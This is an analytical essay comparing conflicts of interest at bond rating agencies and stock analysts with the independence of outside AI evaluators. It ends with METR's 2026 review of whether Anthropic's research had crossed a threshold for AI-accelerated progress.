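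The cutoffs between grades matter because many rules refer to them. US authorities began using ratings to regulate banks' investments in the 1930s, and Moreau (2007) describes a second wave of such rules from the early 1970s. By June 2008, at least 44 rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission used ratings. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that such rules let a rating affect demand for a bond even if it gives investors no information about risk. In the data that Efing and Hau (2015) analysed in *Structured Debt Ratings*, debt rated BBB− paid about 0.9 percentage points more interest than comparable AAA debt, and junk paid 2.6 points more.

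John Moody published the first letter grades for corporate securities in 1909, in a book on railway bonds. For decades, investors paid for ratings. The agency Moody's began charging issuers, the borrowers who sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed four years later.

### What happened when S&P switched

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

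S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise cut the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

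However, the higher ratings may have been partly deserved. A company that pays an agency may also show it more private information, and after the switch issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. An AI evaluator with deeper access could likewise reach more favorable verdicts because it knows more, which would not be leniency. The 1974 switch changed both dependence and, probably, the flow of information, so comparing ratings before and after it can't fully separate the two effects.

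### A rating above what the model allowed

The agencies' most notorious ratings were for structured debt. In a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), an issuer buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling notes in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top one loses money only after losses have used up all the tranches below it. The agency has to decide how large the top tranche can be and still deserve AAA.

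Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 using data from one leading agency. The agency's model estimated how much of a CDO's pool could be lost in a very rare disaster. If the estimate was 30%, the model supported rating the other 70% AAA. An earlier version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2009), reports that the model supported an average AAA share of 63.4%, while the actual average was 75.5%. The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of deals.

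One deal they work through is Independence III, which Bank of America arranged in 2002. Of its $300 million in notes, $248 million, or 82.7%, were in the top class. S&P's model estimated losses of 21.1% of the pool in the AAA scenario, which supported a AAA share of 78.9%. The adjustment was therefore 3.8 percentage points, or about $11 million.

That doesn't prove that S&P was lenient. The AAA scenario implied losses of about $63 million, and the lower tranches could absorb only $52 million. To cover the gap, S&P pointed to surplus interest from the pool and to rules that would repay the top class early if the deal deteriorated. A separate simulation of the deal's cash flows suggested that the top class could survive losses of 22.7%, just over the 21.1% it needed to withstand.

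Among the 408 deals for which Griffin and Tang had the figures, those with more room to spare in the cash-flow simulation tended to receive slightly smaller adjustments. They should have received larger ones if such protections generally explained the adjustments. The manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines also explained almost nothing about the adjustments.

The agency's adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA share. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model result, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%, and in the fifth with the highest it made almost no change. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because if issuers wanted AAA tranches of roughly the same size whatever was in the pool, the gap would be largest where the model supported least. But in that case, the issuer's target determined the rating more than the evidence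 did.

CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The 2009 estimates, which control for other features of the deal, imply that an average-sized adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about a quarter. If the agency's analysts had been using sound judgment to correct the model, larger adjustments should not have predicted worse downgrades.

An exact published standard didn't prevent leniency either. The agency stated the highest probability of default it would accept for AAA, but before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA CDOs met only its AA standard. It then began applying the published limit to new deals while still judging older ones by the looser standard, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. By that time mortgage lenders were failing and a senator had called for testimony from rating agencies. Griffin and Tang conclude that the adjustments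 and the looser standard together left the average AAA tranche with only enough protection for BBB.

None of this shows that fees were the cause, since an overconfident agency might have made the same adjustments without them. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, came closer to identifying the cause by comparing two departments of one agency. The division that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. If the rating division had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test.

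### Bigger clients and more complicated deals

Efing and Hau looked for signs that rating agencies favoured particular clients. They studied 672 deals, mostly European, issued between 1999 and 2011, and measured how much business each issuer gave each of the three big agencies in the year around a deal. They summarised an agency's ratings of a deal as the interest rate those ratings would normally imply, so a lower figure means better ratings.

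Issuers divided their business unevenly among the three agencies. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch, the smallest. Efing and Hau could therefore compare how different agencies treated the same issuer, and they adjusted for late payments in the pool, insurance and other signs of risk. When an issuer's business with an agency was one standard deviation higher, the implied interest rate was 41% lower. The average rate was only 0.10 percentage points, so the favour amounted to about 0.04 percentage points.

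In a simpler comparison, an agency's biggest clients also got more of each deal rated AAA, even though a larger share of the loans in their pools was at least 90 days late.

| Agency | Share of deal below AAA, all clients | Biggest 5% of clients | Late loans, all clients | Biggest 5% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33.1% | 24.5% | 1.24% | 1.55% |
| S&P | 35.0% | 26.9% | 1.60% | 2.19% |
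| Fitch | 24.2% | 16.8% | 1.58% | 2.03% |

The study also comes closer than most to varying both dependence and the difficulty of the judgment. Efing and Hau measured complexity by the number of tranches, and found that agencies favoured issuers who brought them more business, especially in complex deals. Their estimates imply almost no favour for a deal with one tranche, and a favour more than twice as large for ten tranches as for five. This is the best evidence from finance that dependence and difficulty reinforce each other, as we would expect if access makes evaluators more lenient in close cases.

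The agencies blamed complexity for their errors on structured debt, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). Complexity would explain large errors, but not, by itself, why an agency's errors were more generous to clients who brought it more business. In its lawsuit against S&P, the US Justice Department quoted a 2004 memorandum that gave "Client Value Managers", who handled commercial relationships, a role in discussions of rating criteria. S&P and Moody's later settled with the government over inflated ratings.

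Good ratings might also have attracted the business, if issuers sent more work to agencies whose methods happened to suit their deals. This effect, too, would be stronger for complex deals, because the agencies' methods could produce more varied ratings. Efing and Hau can't entirely rule this out, so their result is weaker evidence that agencies feared losing clients than it would be if clients had been randomly assigned.

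### Honest raters and inflated ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed how published ratings could become inflated even if every agency were honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer pays to publish only the forecasts it likes. For a simple asset, the forecasts are nearly identical, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them. As assets become more complex, the forecasts spread out, and the most favorable one lies further above the asset's true value.

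Suppose each agency's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grade. The better of two independent ratings will be 0.56 grades too high on average, and the best of three 0.85 grades too high. If complexity doubles the spread of the errors, both figures double. Investors who know how many opinions an issuer sought could correct for this, so the inflation does harm only if they don't know the number or don't think about it.

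Economists call this rating shopping. Agencies made it easier by giving away their rating software, which let an issuer learn an agency's likely rating in advance. If the issuer and the agency then failed to agree, the bank arranging the deal could pay a small cancellation fee and try another agency. A developer choosing among honest AI evaluators could produce the same effect, and a fuzzy threshold would enlarge it, just as complexity does.

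The evidence that ratings shopping caused the inflation is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which leaves less room to hide a bad one. In a related study, they found that CDOs with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as shopping would predict. Under pure shopping, a second AAA should also be reassuring, because another agency that rated honestly agreed with the first. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with one.

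Griffin and colleagues also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its rival was using more lenient assumptions, which they call catering. This finding suggests that competition among AI evaluators could make each of them more lenient, as well as letting developers choose the most lenient one.

### When a good name is enough

Rating agencies have long said that inflating ratings would hurt their business, because nobody would pay for the opinion of an agency that investors distrusted. People who trust AI evaluators' verdicts make the same argument about METR.

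Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built a formal model to test whether reputation keeps a rating agency honest. They concluded that it does only if enough of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are its main business, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings. A very trusted agency gains the most from a false AAA because investors believe its ratings.

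A hypothetical example shows how other income can discourage an agency from inflating ratings. Suppose a false AAA earns the agency 2 and carries a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would end its business. If the agency would lose only future work worth 6 on complex products, its expected loss is 1.2, so inflating the rating is profitable. If it would also lose other work worth 10, the expected loss rises to 3.2 and inflating becomes unprofitable. But if the chance of exposure falls to one in ten, the expected loss with both kinds of work at stake is only 1.6, and inflating is profitable again.

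On this account, METR is in a better position than S&P was in 2006. Its donations serve the same purpose as the other work, since a favourable verdict doesn't earn them and a scandal could end them. The last step of the example is less reassuring, because it involves questions whose answers outsiders can rarely check.

In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, the value of an agency's reputation also varies with fees, default rates and the competition for analysts. Reputation is worth less in a boom, when there are more fees to win and fewer defaults to expose a bad rating. Efing and Hau's results fit this model. They found that the link between the business an issuer gave an agency and the ratings it received was nearly three times as strong in 2004 to 2006 as in the years outside the boom and the crisis.

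An agency can also build a reputation for toughness by giving low ratings to borrowers who aren't clients. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) model agencies that publish ratings the issuer didn't request. When these ratings are unfavourable, investors come to believe that the agency resists pressure, and other issuers see what may happen if they refuse to pay. This complicates the comparison with open-weight models, because an AI evaluator might judge those models more strictly just to look tough, even if it judged other models fairly.

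### Ordinary corporate bonds

The strongest evidence that rating agencies mainly guard their reputations, rather than protect the issuers who pay them, comes from ordinary corporate bonds. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) matched about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with the prices of the issuers' bonds. If an agency delays downgrades to protect its clients, investors will notice the trouble and mark the bonds down well before it acts. The timing of price falls strongly favoured the reputation explanation.

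This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues as much as it seems to. They studied the first rating a bond received, while Covitz and Harrison studied later changes, when the bond already had a market price that could show an agency was slow to act. Corporate issuers also had less power to punish an agency than issuers of structured debt did. Nearly all large American corporate bonds issued from 2002 to 2006 had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, as *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) points out, because investors expected both. A corporate issuer could therefore hardly threaten to drop either agency. Issuers of structured debt could, and a few large ones supplied much of the business in that market.

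Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a similar divide within Moody's. From 2000 to 2008 structured finance was the agency's largest source of revenue, and structured products defaulted unusually often compared with other debt with the same grades.

Credit ratings can rank securities correctly by risk and still be too high. In defense of the issuer-pays model, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) notes that over ten years, higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. The ratings therefore carried information, but an agency could raise every rating by two grades without changing the order. Investors who bought AAA securities for their safety needed the level to be right, as does anyone judging whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold.

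### How far the comparison carries

For AI evaluators, the most worrying part of this history is that agencies inflated ratings even though defaults would eventually expose the inflation. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample were still AAA. There may never be a comparable test of verdicts about models that stay inside a company.

Ratings were harder to check than they look. Fitch's standard allowed a AAA tranche a 0.08% chance of default over seven years, or fewer than one default in a thousand tranches. In good times, a AAA tranche that deserved only AA would almost never have defaulted, so for years there was very little evidence that the agencies' ratings were too high. A verdict about a released model's hacking ability may be tested in practice much sooner.

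The agencies' revenue grew with every deal they approved, while METR takes no fees from developers, so its everyday temptation to be lenient should be weaker. But a falling-out could hurt METR more, because only a few companies build frontier models. Efing and Hau's data include 949 issuers, and an agency that lost one of the large ones still had others to rate.

Issuers had a stronger reason to want a good verdict than AI developers do now. Independence III could not sell its top notes without AAA ratings from both S&P and Moody's, but OpenAI can release a model whatever METR concludes. If a law or large customers required a favourable verdict from an outside evaluator, developers would have more reason to press for one.

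Developers might not be the only ones pressing for leniency. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Fazeli suggests that the agency's clients wanted to hold those bonds without the extra capital required for lower-rated ones. Governments and businesses eager to use a powerful model could have similar reasons to welcome a lenient evaluator, even one that didn't depend on the developer.

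## Stock analysts who need access to management

Stock analysts are the closest parallel to AI evaluators because they risk losing information if they annoy the companies they judge, whereas rating agencies risked losing fees. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes earnings forecasts and recommendations to buy, hold or sell companies' shares. The companies don't pay for this research, but their managers know more about the next quarter's results than any outsider.

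Until October 2000, no American rule clearly stopped managers from sharing this knowledge with the analysts they favoured, whether by phone or in closed conference calls. Analysts had good reason to want it, because those who forecast more accurately than their peers are less likely to lose their jobs, as Ke and Yu (2006) point out in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*. An analyst whom managers shut out could fall behind others who were no more talented.

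Employers value access too. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016) followed analysts whose brokerages had closed. Those whom companies had often invited to ask questions early in earnings calls did better in the job market than their former colleagues, partly because of their connections to managers and partly because of their skill.

### How a biased forecast can be more accurate

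Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that analysts may have to be slightly optimistic to be as accurate as possible. In Lim's model, analysts try to minimise the expected squared error of their forecasts, b² + v, where b is the bias (the average amount by which forecasts exceed actual earnings) and v is the variance (how widely the errors scatter around that average).

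If managers tell more to analysts who flatter them, raising the bias b lowers the variance v. A small bias adds almost nothing to the expected squared error, because the square of a small number is tiny, and the extra information reduces the error by more than that. The most accurate forecast is therefore slightly too high on average.

In a hypothetical example with b in cents per share, a predictable company has v = 4 − b. Its expected squared error is b² − b + 4, which is lowest when b is 0.5. An uncertain company, where managers' hints are worth twice as much, has v = 16 − 2b. Its expected squared error is b² − 2b + 16, which is lowest when b is 1.

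| Bias (cents) | Expected squared error, predictable company | Expected squared error, uncertain company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 15.25 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 15.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 16.00 |

If each cent of bias lowers v by k, the best bias is k/2, whether the starting variance is 4 or 16. Uncertainty therefore increases bias only if it makes managers' information more valuable. That is plausible, since an analyst who can already forecast well from public figures has less to learn from a phone call, but it needs evidence.

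Readers might benefit from this arrangement. If they know that an analyst's forecasts for the uncertain company are 1 cent too high on average, they can subtract the cent, which leaves an expected squared error of 14, compared with 16 for an unbiased analyst who has no access. They can't correct a verdict of "below the threshold" in the same way, because they can't tell from it how close the result was to the threshold.

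### Optimism about unpredictable companies

Lim's data fitted the prediction. Analysts' quarterly forecasts from 1984 to 1996 were more optimistic for companies whose earnings were harder to predict. Lim measured predictability by how much a company's share price moved each week for reasons unrelated to the wider market. Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998) had already found a similar pattern in annual forecasts from Value Line, an investment research firm.

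Eames and Glover (2017) found only a small effect when they repeated Lim's analysis in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, using 73,815 quarterly observations of companies from the same years. On average, forecasts were too high by about 0.1% of the share price, or 2 cents on a $20 share. Other things being equal, forecasts were only about 0.2 cents higher for a company whose earnings were one standard deviation less predictable.

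The same researchers had challenged the pattern in 2003, finding that it disappeared from Value Line's forecasts once they controlled for how much companies earned. Forecasts tend to be too high for companies with very low earnings, and extreme earnings are also the hardest to predict. Analysts could therefore seem to flatter unpredictable companies only because those companies had more bad quarters.

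Adjusting for actual earnings, however, removes part of the error that the study is trying to explain, because an unexpectedly bad result both lowers a company's earnings and makes the forecast look more optimistic. Gu (2004) suggested adjusting for the forecast level instead, since analysts know their own forecasts in advance. Eames and Glover (2017) tried both adjustments. The table shows how analysts treated less predictable companies compared with more predictable ones.

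| Period | Lim's method | Adjusting for actual earnings | Adjusting for forecast earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | More optimistic | More pessimistic | More optimistic |
| 1997–2000 | No clear difference | More pessimistic | More pessimistic |
| 2001–2007 | No clear difference | More pessimistic | More pessimistic, but weakly |

Lim's result holds under the fairer adjustment in its own period, 1984 to 1996, but not in later ones. It also seems to depend on which companies are in the sample. Among companies that Value Line ranked for predictability, analysts were more pessimistic about the less predictable ones even in Lim's period and by Lim's own measure of predictability.

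### Skewed earnings

*Earnings skewness and analyst forecast bias* (Gu and Wu, 2003) offers an explanation for part of the bias that doesn't involve managers. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share in four quarters out of five and 50 cents in the fifth. Its average earnings are 90 cents. An analyst who always forecasts 90 cents will be wrong by 16 cents on average, while one who always forecasts the median, $1.00, will be wrong by 10 cents. The second analyst's forecasts are more accurate by this measure, but they are 10 cents too high on average.

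If this were the whole explanation, bias would depend on how lopsided a company's results were, not on how widely they varied. *Are Analysts' Loss Functions Asymmetric?* (Clatworthy, Peel and Pope, 2005) tested this with 79,653 quarterly observations. It measured the spread and lopsidedness of each company's forecast errors over the previous eight quarters. Spread explained the bias better than lopsidedness did, and it still mattered after lopsidedness was taken into account.

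Clatworthy and colleagues concluded that analysts consider it worse to forecast too low than too high. Fear of losing access could explain this, but so could a wish to help their employer win banking business. The two measures were closely correlated, and neither by itself explained more than 3% of the variation in errors.

More recently, Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov studied 2,640 companies from 1986 to 2016. *UCLA Anderson Review* reports that they found analysts too generous about financially weak companies, whose results are difficult to forecast, so the generosity might be a response to either the weakness or the uncertainty.

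### Managers who wanted lower forecasts

Shortly before a company announces its results, its managers may want a low forecast that they can beat, whereas Lim assumed that managers like high forecasts. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001), in *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, described how analysts' forecasts often start too high and end too low. Managers have a personal reason to like this pattern, since companies usually let executives sell their shares only after an earnings announcement, and beating the forecast helps the share price.

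So the pessimism that Eames and Glover found can also be a sign of managers' influence. They argue that analysts with little other information rely more on a company's guidance, which lets managers persuade them to lower their forecasts. On this view, uncertainty makes analysts easier to influence, and whether their forecasts are too high or too low depends on what managers want at the time. The idea is plausible but hard to refute, because it can explain optimism and pessimism equally well. For a fair test, researchers have to establish what managers wanted before they look at the forecasts.

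AI developers can have wishes that are just as mixed. They may welcome striking findings about a model's abilities but not a verdict that delays its release.

### What analysts gained by pleasing managers

Ke and Yu compared analysts from 1983 to June 2000, using about 229,000 records, each covering one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year. They sorted analysts by whether their first and last forecasts of the year were above the company's actual earnings, and ranked the last forecast's accuracy from 0 to 100 against those of other analysts covering the same company.

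Analysts who started too high and finished at or below the actual figure scored about 6.5 points higher for accuracy than the rest. They were also more accurate than analysts who had moved from too low to too high, so the advantage didn't come merely from changing their minds. Analysts who were too optimistic all year did worse. Flattery alone therefore doesn't seem to have gotten analysts better information, which is a further problem for the simple version of Lim's theory.

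The analysts who followed the pattern managers liked were also less likely to lose their jobs. In an average year, 15% of analysts left the database or moved from a large broker to a small one. An analyst who followed the pattern one standard deviation more often than average was about 1 percentage point less likely to do either. Ke and Yu couldn't tell who had been fired and who had left for something better. Well-informed analysts may also have simply followed the company's guidance closely, without meaning to do managers a favour.

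If access matters most where evidence is poor, the advantage should be larger for companies that are hard to forecast. For annual forecasts it rose only slightly, from 6.1 points to 6.8, and for quarterly forecasts the increase was not statistically significant. This is modest support for the idea that dependence and uncertainty reinforce each other, and considerably weaker than Efing and Hau's evidence from complex debt.

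### What happened to critics

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs that managers punished critical analysts. They couldn't listen to private calls, so they inferred access from forecast accuracy. If managers tell an analyst less after an unfavourable recommendation, that analyst's forecasts should get worse relative to other analysts'.

The University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) describes a study of roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who upgraded a company improved their relative accuracy significantly more than those who downgraded one. Matsumoto said managers could bar critics from meetings, cancel appointments, not return their calls or refuse to take their questions.

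Punishment explains the gap better than inattention does. An analyst might pay less attention to a company after telling clients to avoid it, which would also make the forecasts worse. But the gap appeared only before October 2000, when Regulation Fair Disclosure began restricting private disclosures, and the rule gave analysts no obvious reason to pay more attention to companies they disliked.

This may be the most relevant evidence about analysts for AI evaluators, because a recommendation resembles a verdict on a capability threshold more than an earnings forecast does. The analyst has to choose a category, and no later figure plainly settles whether "hold" should have been "sell". However, Chen and Matsumoto studied how managers responded to recommendations, and did not test whether analysts softened them in close calls. Francis and Philbrick (1993) had suggested that analysts might publish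 a generous earnings forecast to make up for an unfavourable recommendation. An AI evaluator could similarly surround a harsh verdict with praise.

### Removing the private channel

Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect on October 23, 2000, required companies to make any deliberate disclosure of important information public and to promptly publish any important information they disclosed by accident. In its final rule, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that without such a rule analysts might "feel pressured to report favorably about a company" to keep their access. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, thought analysts were too cosy with executives, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The securities industry's trade group objected that executives might respond by telling the public less.

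The rule was close to an experiment in removing what a dependent judge stands to lose, and the difference that Chen and Matsumoto had found disappeared, as expected. But they had less than two years of data from after the change, so they could have missed a smaller difference. Matsumoto said the rule had discouraged managers from using some of the tactics that kept analysts from publishing negative reports.

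Companies still favoured some analysts by choosing whose questions to answer on public conference calls. Mayew (2008) studied transcripts of these calls in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*. Analysts whose current recommendations were more favourable were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company took part less afterwards, unless they were prestigious.

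Everyone on a public call hears the answer, but Mayew argues that the analyst who asks can learn more from it by combining it with private research. Managers may not be the only cause of the pattern, since analysts also decide whether to ask. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) later studied ethnic minority analysts' participation in earnings calls and found evidence that both analysts' and managers' choices mattered.

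Managers may prefer friendly questions simply to avoid awkward ones, without meaning to punish anyone. *Playing Favorites* reports, for example, that 11 analysts covered Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, but that the company let only a select few take part in its April 2007 call. *Casting Conference Calls*, another version of the same research, found that companies that disproportionately called on bullish analysts later had more disappointing earnings and had to correct their accounts more often. The pattern also appeared in Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

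Private contact between analysts and managers also continued after the rule, which banned selective disclosure of important facts but still let managers decide whom to meet. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, studied brokers that host conferences where investors meet company managers. These brokers' earnings forecasts were more accurate and timely than other brokers'. Share prices also moved more when the host brokers' analysts changed a recommendation, especially in the days after a conference.

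The rule's effect on earnings forecasts is harder to judge. Eames and Glover found no significant difference between 1997–2000 and 2001–2007 in how analysts treated unpredictable companies. But the link Lim had found was already gone by 1997, so the rule could not have removed it. An earlier law may have weakened the link. In December 1995 Congress made it legally safer for companies to publish their own forecasts, and many more began to do so, which would have made private hints less valuable. Forecasts had also stopped being too high on average, and after 1996 they were slightly too low.

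### How far the comparison carries to AI evaluators

AI developers could just as easily use the punishments that Matsumoto listed against an evaluator. Mayew's results suggest that these would mainly affect small or little-known evaluators, while METR's reputation might protect it. But in Ke and Yu's data, the analysts who gave forecasts that managers liked tended to be more experienced and to work for larger brokers. Managers gain most from the cooperation of people whom investors listen to, so a good reputation can also give developers more reason to court an evaluator.

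Public disclosure would be much harder in AI. Earnings guidance can go to every investor at once, but developers have good reasons to keep secret some of what evaluators see. A law could instead guarantee evaluators access. The experience with conference calls suggests that such a law would have to cover staff's time and answers as well as formal permission to test a model.

Anyone can also compare an analyst's forecast with the earnings the company announces each quarter, a check that AI evaluators mostly don't face. The average record in Ke and Yu's data was for a company followed by 21 analysts, while an AI model kept inside a company may have only one outside evaluator.

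Lim's analysts want access only to improve their accuracy, and too much bias would make them less accurate. An evaluator may also want access to stay in business. Suppose a bias of b gains it kb in continued access and reduces its accuracy by b², but readers notice only a share d of that reduction. The evaluator will then minimise db² − kb by choosing a bias of k/(2d). With k at 1, the bias is 0.5 if readers notice the whole reduction and 2.5 if they notice only a fifth of it.

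In other ways, analysts face more pressure to be generous than METR does. Their employers may want investment-banking business from the companies they cover. Brokers also earn commissions when clients trade. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, explain that brokers want optimistic forecasts to attract new buyers, because few investors are willing to bet against a share. *Broker Trading Volume* found that optimistic forecasts were associated with more trading through the analyst's firm, and that firms were less likely to demote analysts who generated more trading.

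Ke and Yu found the same link between forecasts that please managers, accuracy and job security at brokers that did no investment banking, so banking can't be the whole cause. Commissions could still be a cause, but they don't explain why an analyst's forecasts would become relatively less accurate after a downgrade, or why that would stop once managers had to share important information with everyone. There is therefore stronger evidence that managers used access to reward and punish analysts than that fear of losing access made analysts' judgments more generous.

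## What evaluators have written about models near a threshold

By December 2026, METR, SecureBio and UK AISI had all written reviews of models near a threshold. These reviews are more direct evidence of how AI evaluators behave than comparisons with stock analysts and rating agencies. METR usually accepted the developer's overall conclusion but criticized the argument for it. It came closest to openly disagreeing about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

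### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out capability thresholds and safeguards. One threshold, which METR describes as an early warning, concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect that overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

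Both conditions leave room for judgment. Someone must choose a measure of overall capability and decide when AI began to contribute "much". Because expected progress counts, a forecast could be enough to cross the threshold before anyone has measured a doubling. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to establish than a probable cause.

Anthropic has also changed the baseline. An earlier version of its policy set the threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. The fastest sustained rate in a period can't be lower than the average, so it is usually harder to double, though the two versions cover different periods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. The current policy took effect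 on July 8, a week before the date METR's review uses for the models it covers. Companies have good reasons to clarify a vague threshold, but changing it when models are near it makes it harder to say what crossing it would have meant a few months earlier.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

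The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best estimate but left out the doubt. Someone who read only that sentence would have thought the threshold was still some way off, when the private version showed that it was a close call.

METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The speed-up was 1.5% below the threshold of two, so a baseline 1.5% lower would have put it at the threshold, and nobody can measure past progress in AI that precisely.

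In its November 5 review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arises.

Anthropic had used the same word, "plausible", in private. METR therefore disagreed with what Anthropic had told the public, but hardly at all with what it had told METR. The review's main effect was to make public a doubt that Anthropic already had.

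Anthropic sometimes describes itself in unflattering ways. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the same August report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model that seemed stronger than the company's best released one.

### One set of scores, several speeds

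METR published a longer assessment of the acceleration on the same day as its review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, and did as much work as roughly 2.5 full-time staff would have done in that time. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

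Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported the finding as about twice the pace of a year earlier.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability curve, the chance that the true figure was above two is between 40% and 50%.

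The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices change the answer by more.

| How the pace was estimated | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
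| An outsider's fit, with a separate jump when Mythos appeared | 1.63 |

METR said most of its alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. It offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists these ranges as important limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

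The outsider's figure comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redrew METR's graph in several ways with an AI model's help. METR had argued against a one-time jump as the whole explanation. dprkay found that a jump followed by a steeper slope also matched the data quite well. dprkay did not accuse METR of anything improper but worried that the graph's trend lines framed the data too strongly.

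*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the two estimates from system cards. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz points out that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. METR's deeper access therefore made its finding less comfortable for Anthropic. This differs from cases where deeper access goes with kinder verdicts, as it may have for credit raters in the 1970s, and outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator was better informed or favouring the company.

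### The evidence readers did not get

Anthropic redacted some of the evidence on which METR based its judgment. METR says it couldn't describe, among other things, important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The forecasts matter because the threshold counts expected as well as observed progress. Readers can use the published graph to argue about the observed rate, but they have almost no way to check what Anthropic expected.

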